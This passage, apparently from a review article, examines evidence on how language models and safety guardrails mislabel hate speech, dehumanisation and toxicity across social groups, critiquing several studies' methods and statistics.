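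Saffari and colleagues also report that models over-predicted dehumanisation for some targets, such as gay men, and under-predicted it for others, such as refugees. In the 2024 version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 similarly over-predicted it for gay and transgender people and missed more of it for refugees, immigrants and the working class.

The names could explain this pattern, but so could the wording, because people dehumanise different groups in different words and the study did not swap the names. The texts that GPT-3.5 missed with every prompt included complaints about "swarms" of people and about a group spreading across the UK like a plague. Such metaphors are common in political argument about migration, and a model may treat them as political opinion. In the swap test, where only the name differed, Hy4 gave that kind of reason when it classified a hostile sentence about immigrants in government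 as commentary on policy. So the name probably accounts for some of the missed dehumanisation of refugees, but nobody has measured how much.

The statistics also don't establish whether the models make more mistakes about some groups than others. Saffari and colleagues report that the error rates for the worst-affected groups were significant, but they tested them against an error rate of zero, which shows only that the models make some mistakes about each group. The measure of over-prediction in the 2024 version depends on the mix of texts about a group, because it divides the group's false alarms by all those texts, including the dehumanising ones, which can't produce false alarms. If a model called every text dehumanising, a group with 40 dehumanising texts and 10 other hateful ones would score 20%, and a group with the opposite mix would score 80%, although the model treated them identically.

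### Separating toxicity from its target

*Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) presents a benchmark that separately scores how well a model identifies targets and toxicity. For each text, the model has to classify it as toxic or non-toxic, select its target from 24 options (including "no target") and mark the words that make it toxic. The benchmark combines about 300,000 texts from five older datasets, and students labelled 11,498 of them by hand.

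The table gives results on 982 of the hand-labelled texts. The top row shows results from the best fine-tuned model for each task, all related to BERT. The other rows show results from language models that received instructions but no examples.

| Model | Toxicity (accuracy) | Target (accuracy) | Toxic words (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
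| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| o4-mini | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

GPT-4o and Claude identified the target almost as well as the fine-tuned model but were worse at finding the words that made a text toxic. This could be because they respond to the name more than to the context, but a simpler explanation is that only the fine-tuned model could learn from the training data how annotators tended to mark words. The annotators themselves disagreed about the words (agreement was 0.55), and in a third of the toxic texts they marked the whole sentence.

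Telling the models who a text targeted did not improve their toxicity judgements, and asking them to reason step by step generally did not help either. Atil and colleagues conclude that language models are weak at social reasoning. The models' accuracy on toxicity ranged from 41% to 100% across groups, though some groups had fewer than ten test texts.

Relying on group names doesn't lower a model's score on the benchmark, and may raise it. In the hand-labelled data, 75% of the texts about Black people are toxic, compared with 33% of those about Native Americans, and the test texts are a random sample of the same data. Based on the published counts, giving each text the more common label for its target group would be right for about 62% of the test texts, compared with 53% for calling every text harmless. A fine-tuned model can learn the group-based rule from the training data, so its lead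 of one to four points over the language models in the table does not show that it is better at recognising toxicity.

### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of people to label texts, then use the labels to train or test other systems. If a model relies on group names, that reliance can spread through its labels, just as human annotators' views of a group can.

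In 2024, Zhang, Harris and Moosavi had GPT-3.5 label 20,000 tweets about Muslims, and it marked 1,208 as blatantly dehumanising. They then trained RoBERTa and three sizes of another language model, Flan-T5, on balanced samples of 400 or 2,000 of the labelled tweets. The best of these smaller models was 61% accurate at telling dehumanisation from other hate, compared with 69% for GPT-3.5. On the mixed texts, the best smaller model reached 67% and GPT-3.5 reached 75%.

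The researchers concluded that GPT-3.5's labels were not good enough for training and that the task still needs human experts. The labels may not be the only problem, because every training tweet was about one group and came from one platform, while the test texts covered many groups. Training the same models on human labels would have separated these causes, but the study reports no such comparison.

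Newer models also make more errors for some groups than for others. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, used GPT-5-mini to label machine-written texts about 34 groups, and checked it on 7,838 texts that already had human labels. It matched 86% of the human labels, but labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians, 0.76 for those about Black people and 0.75 for those about Asian people. The texts differed between groups, so the group names may not be the cause. Becker and colleagues then used GPT-5-mini's labels to grade hate-speech detectors, which favours detectors that make the same mistakes.

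In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) isolated the effect of a person's name rather than a group's. Törnberg wrote 211 short texts such as "Hi, I'm [NAME]. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." One copy of each text had a first name associated with white Americans, and another had a name of the same gender associated with Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic people. Nineteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, giving about four million answers in total.

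The effect is the difference in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points. The table gives some of the clearest results, averaged over all 19 models.

| Question | Names compared with white names | Average difference | Models with a difference in that direction | Models where it was significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hireable? | Arab | +7.6 | 19 | 12 |
| Self-disciplined? | Black | −6.0 | 18 | 7 |
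| Intelligent? | Asian | +4.3 | 17 | 4 |
| Confident? | Asian | −3.6 | 18 | 3 |
| Gossipy? | Black | +1.9 | 18 | 2 |
| Aggressive? | Black | +1.2 | 18 | 1 |

Most effects were small, and only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group were significant. Törnberg puts more weight on how often the models agreed on the direction. That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all the models saw the same texts and names. Some names also suggest things other than group membership. The list for Black women includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest an older generation, and the list for Arabs includes Arlene and Rajesh, which are not typically Arab names. Some of the differences may therefore reflect age or have no clear meaning.

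The hiring result is the opposite of the usual human bias, in which employers call back fewer applicants with minority names. Törnberg suggests that safety training overcorrected this well-known problem but did not correct less visible stereotypes. If so, the effect of a name depends on the question, and a developer who tested only hiring would be misled about how names affect the model's other answers.

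These experiments concern text annotation in general. None of the 39 questions asked about hate or toxicity, and the named person was the speaker of the text, not someone it attacked. Törnberg tested toxicity only in a separate experiment on dialect, with 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration. On average, the models labeled the messages toxic 9 percentage points more often when they were written in African American English than when the same content was in standard American English. Eighteen of the 19 models showed a difference in that direction.

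### Safety filters and moderation

Some general-purpose language models now decide whether to flag posts. Companies adapt others into guardrails, which check a user's request or a chatbot's reply against a list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, uses 14 categories based on the company's usage policy. Developers also use moderation tools to remove text before training, which can shape the resulting models. According to Becker and colleagues, OpenAI cleaned data for GPT-4 with its own moderation service.

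*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrails on sentences from web pages that mentioned a gender or a region. The table covers only sentences that at least one of four older filters had already flagged, and gives the percentage that each guardrail flagged. The last row gives the percentage for one of those older filters, a simple list of sexual words.

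| System | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 19.4 |
| MD-Judge | 48.1 | 33.0 | 43.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3 | 43.6 | 56.5 | 42.1 |
| List of sexual words | 76.8 | 48.5 | 61.4 | 47.3 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that these systems erase marginalised groups. But the guardrails may have reacted to sexual vocabulary, which was more common in the sentences about women and transgender people (bottom row). Jin and colleagues' target swap supports this explanation, because Llama Guard 3 scored sentences about women lower in that test. Sexual vocabulary may also explain the most extreme result. Llama Guard flagged 96% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, but the list of sexual words flagged 99% of them.

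A guardrail that removes harmless sentences about women because they mention sex still makes women less visible. Two students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91% of those the guardrails flagged. However, the students were deciding whether a sentence should stay in a model's training data, while the guardrails were checking for many kinds of harm. For example, among sentences that none of the older filters had flagged, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy.

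Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared guardrails with general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. One of the benchmarks includes harmless statements about minority groups.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 85% | 8% |
| The same model after training on reasoning | 17% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 10% | 54% |
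| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% |

Given the same instruction, some models flagged too much harmless content and others missed too much harmful content, so replacing a classifier with a language model does not in itself make moderation stricter or more lenient. The guardrails flagged fewer harmless items than the general-purpose models, but several missed more of the harmful content outside the categories they were built for. These results are averages across all seven benchmarks, so they don't show how many of the false alarms a group's name caused.

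Reclaimed slurs are a harder test. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared general-purpose models with moderation models on tweets containing slurs and found that neither type was consistently better. GPT-4o did slightly better than OpenAI's moderation model, Llama 3 and Llama Guard 3 performed almost equally, and Google's ShieldGemma did better than the general-purpose Gemma. Perspective API was among the weakest systems.
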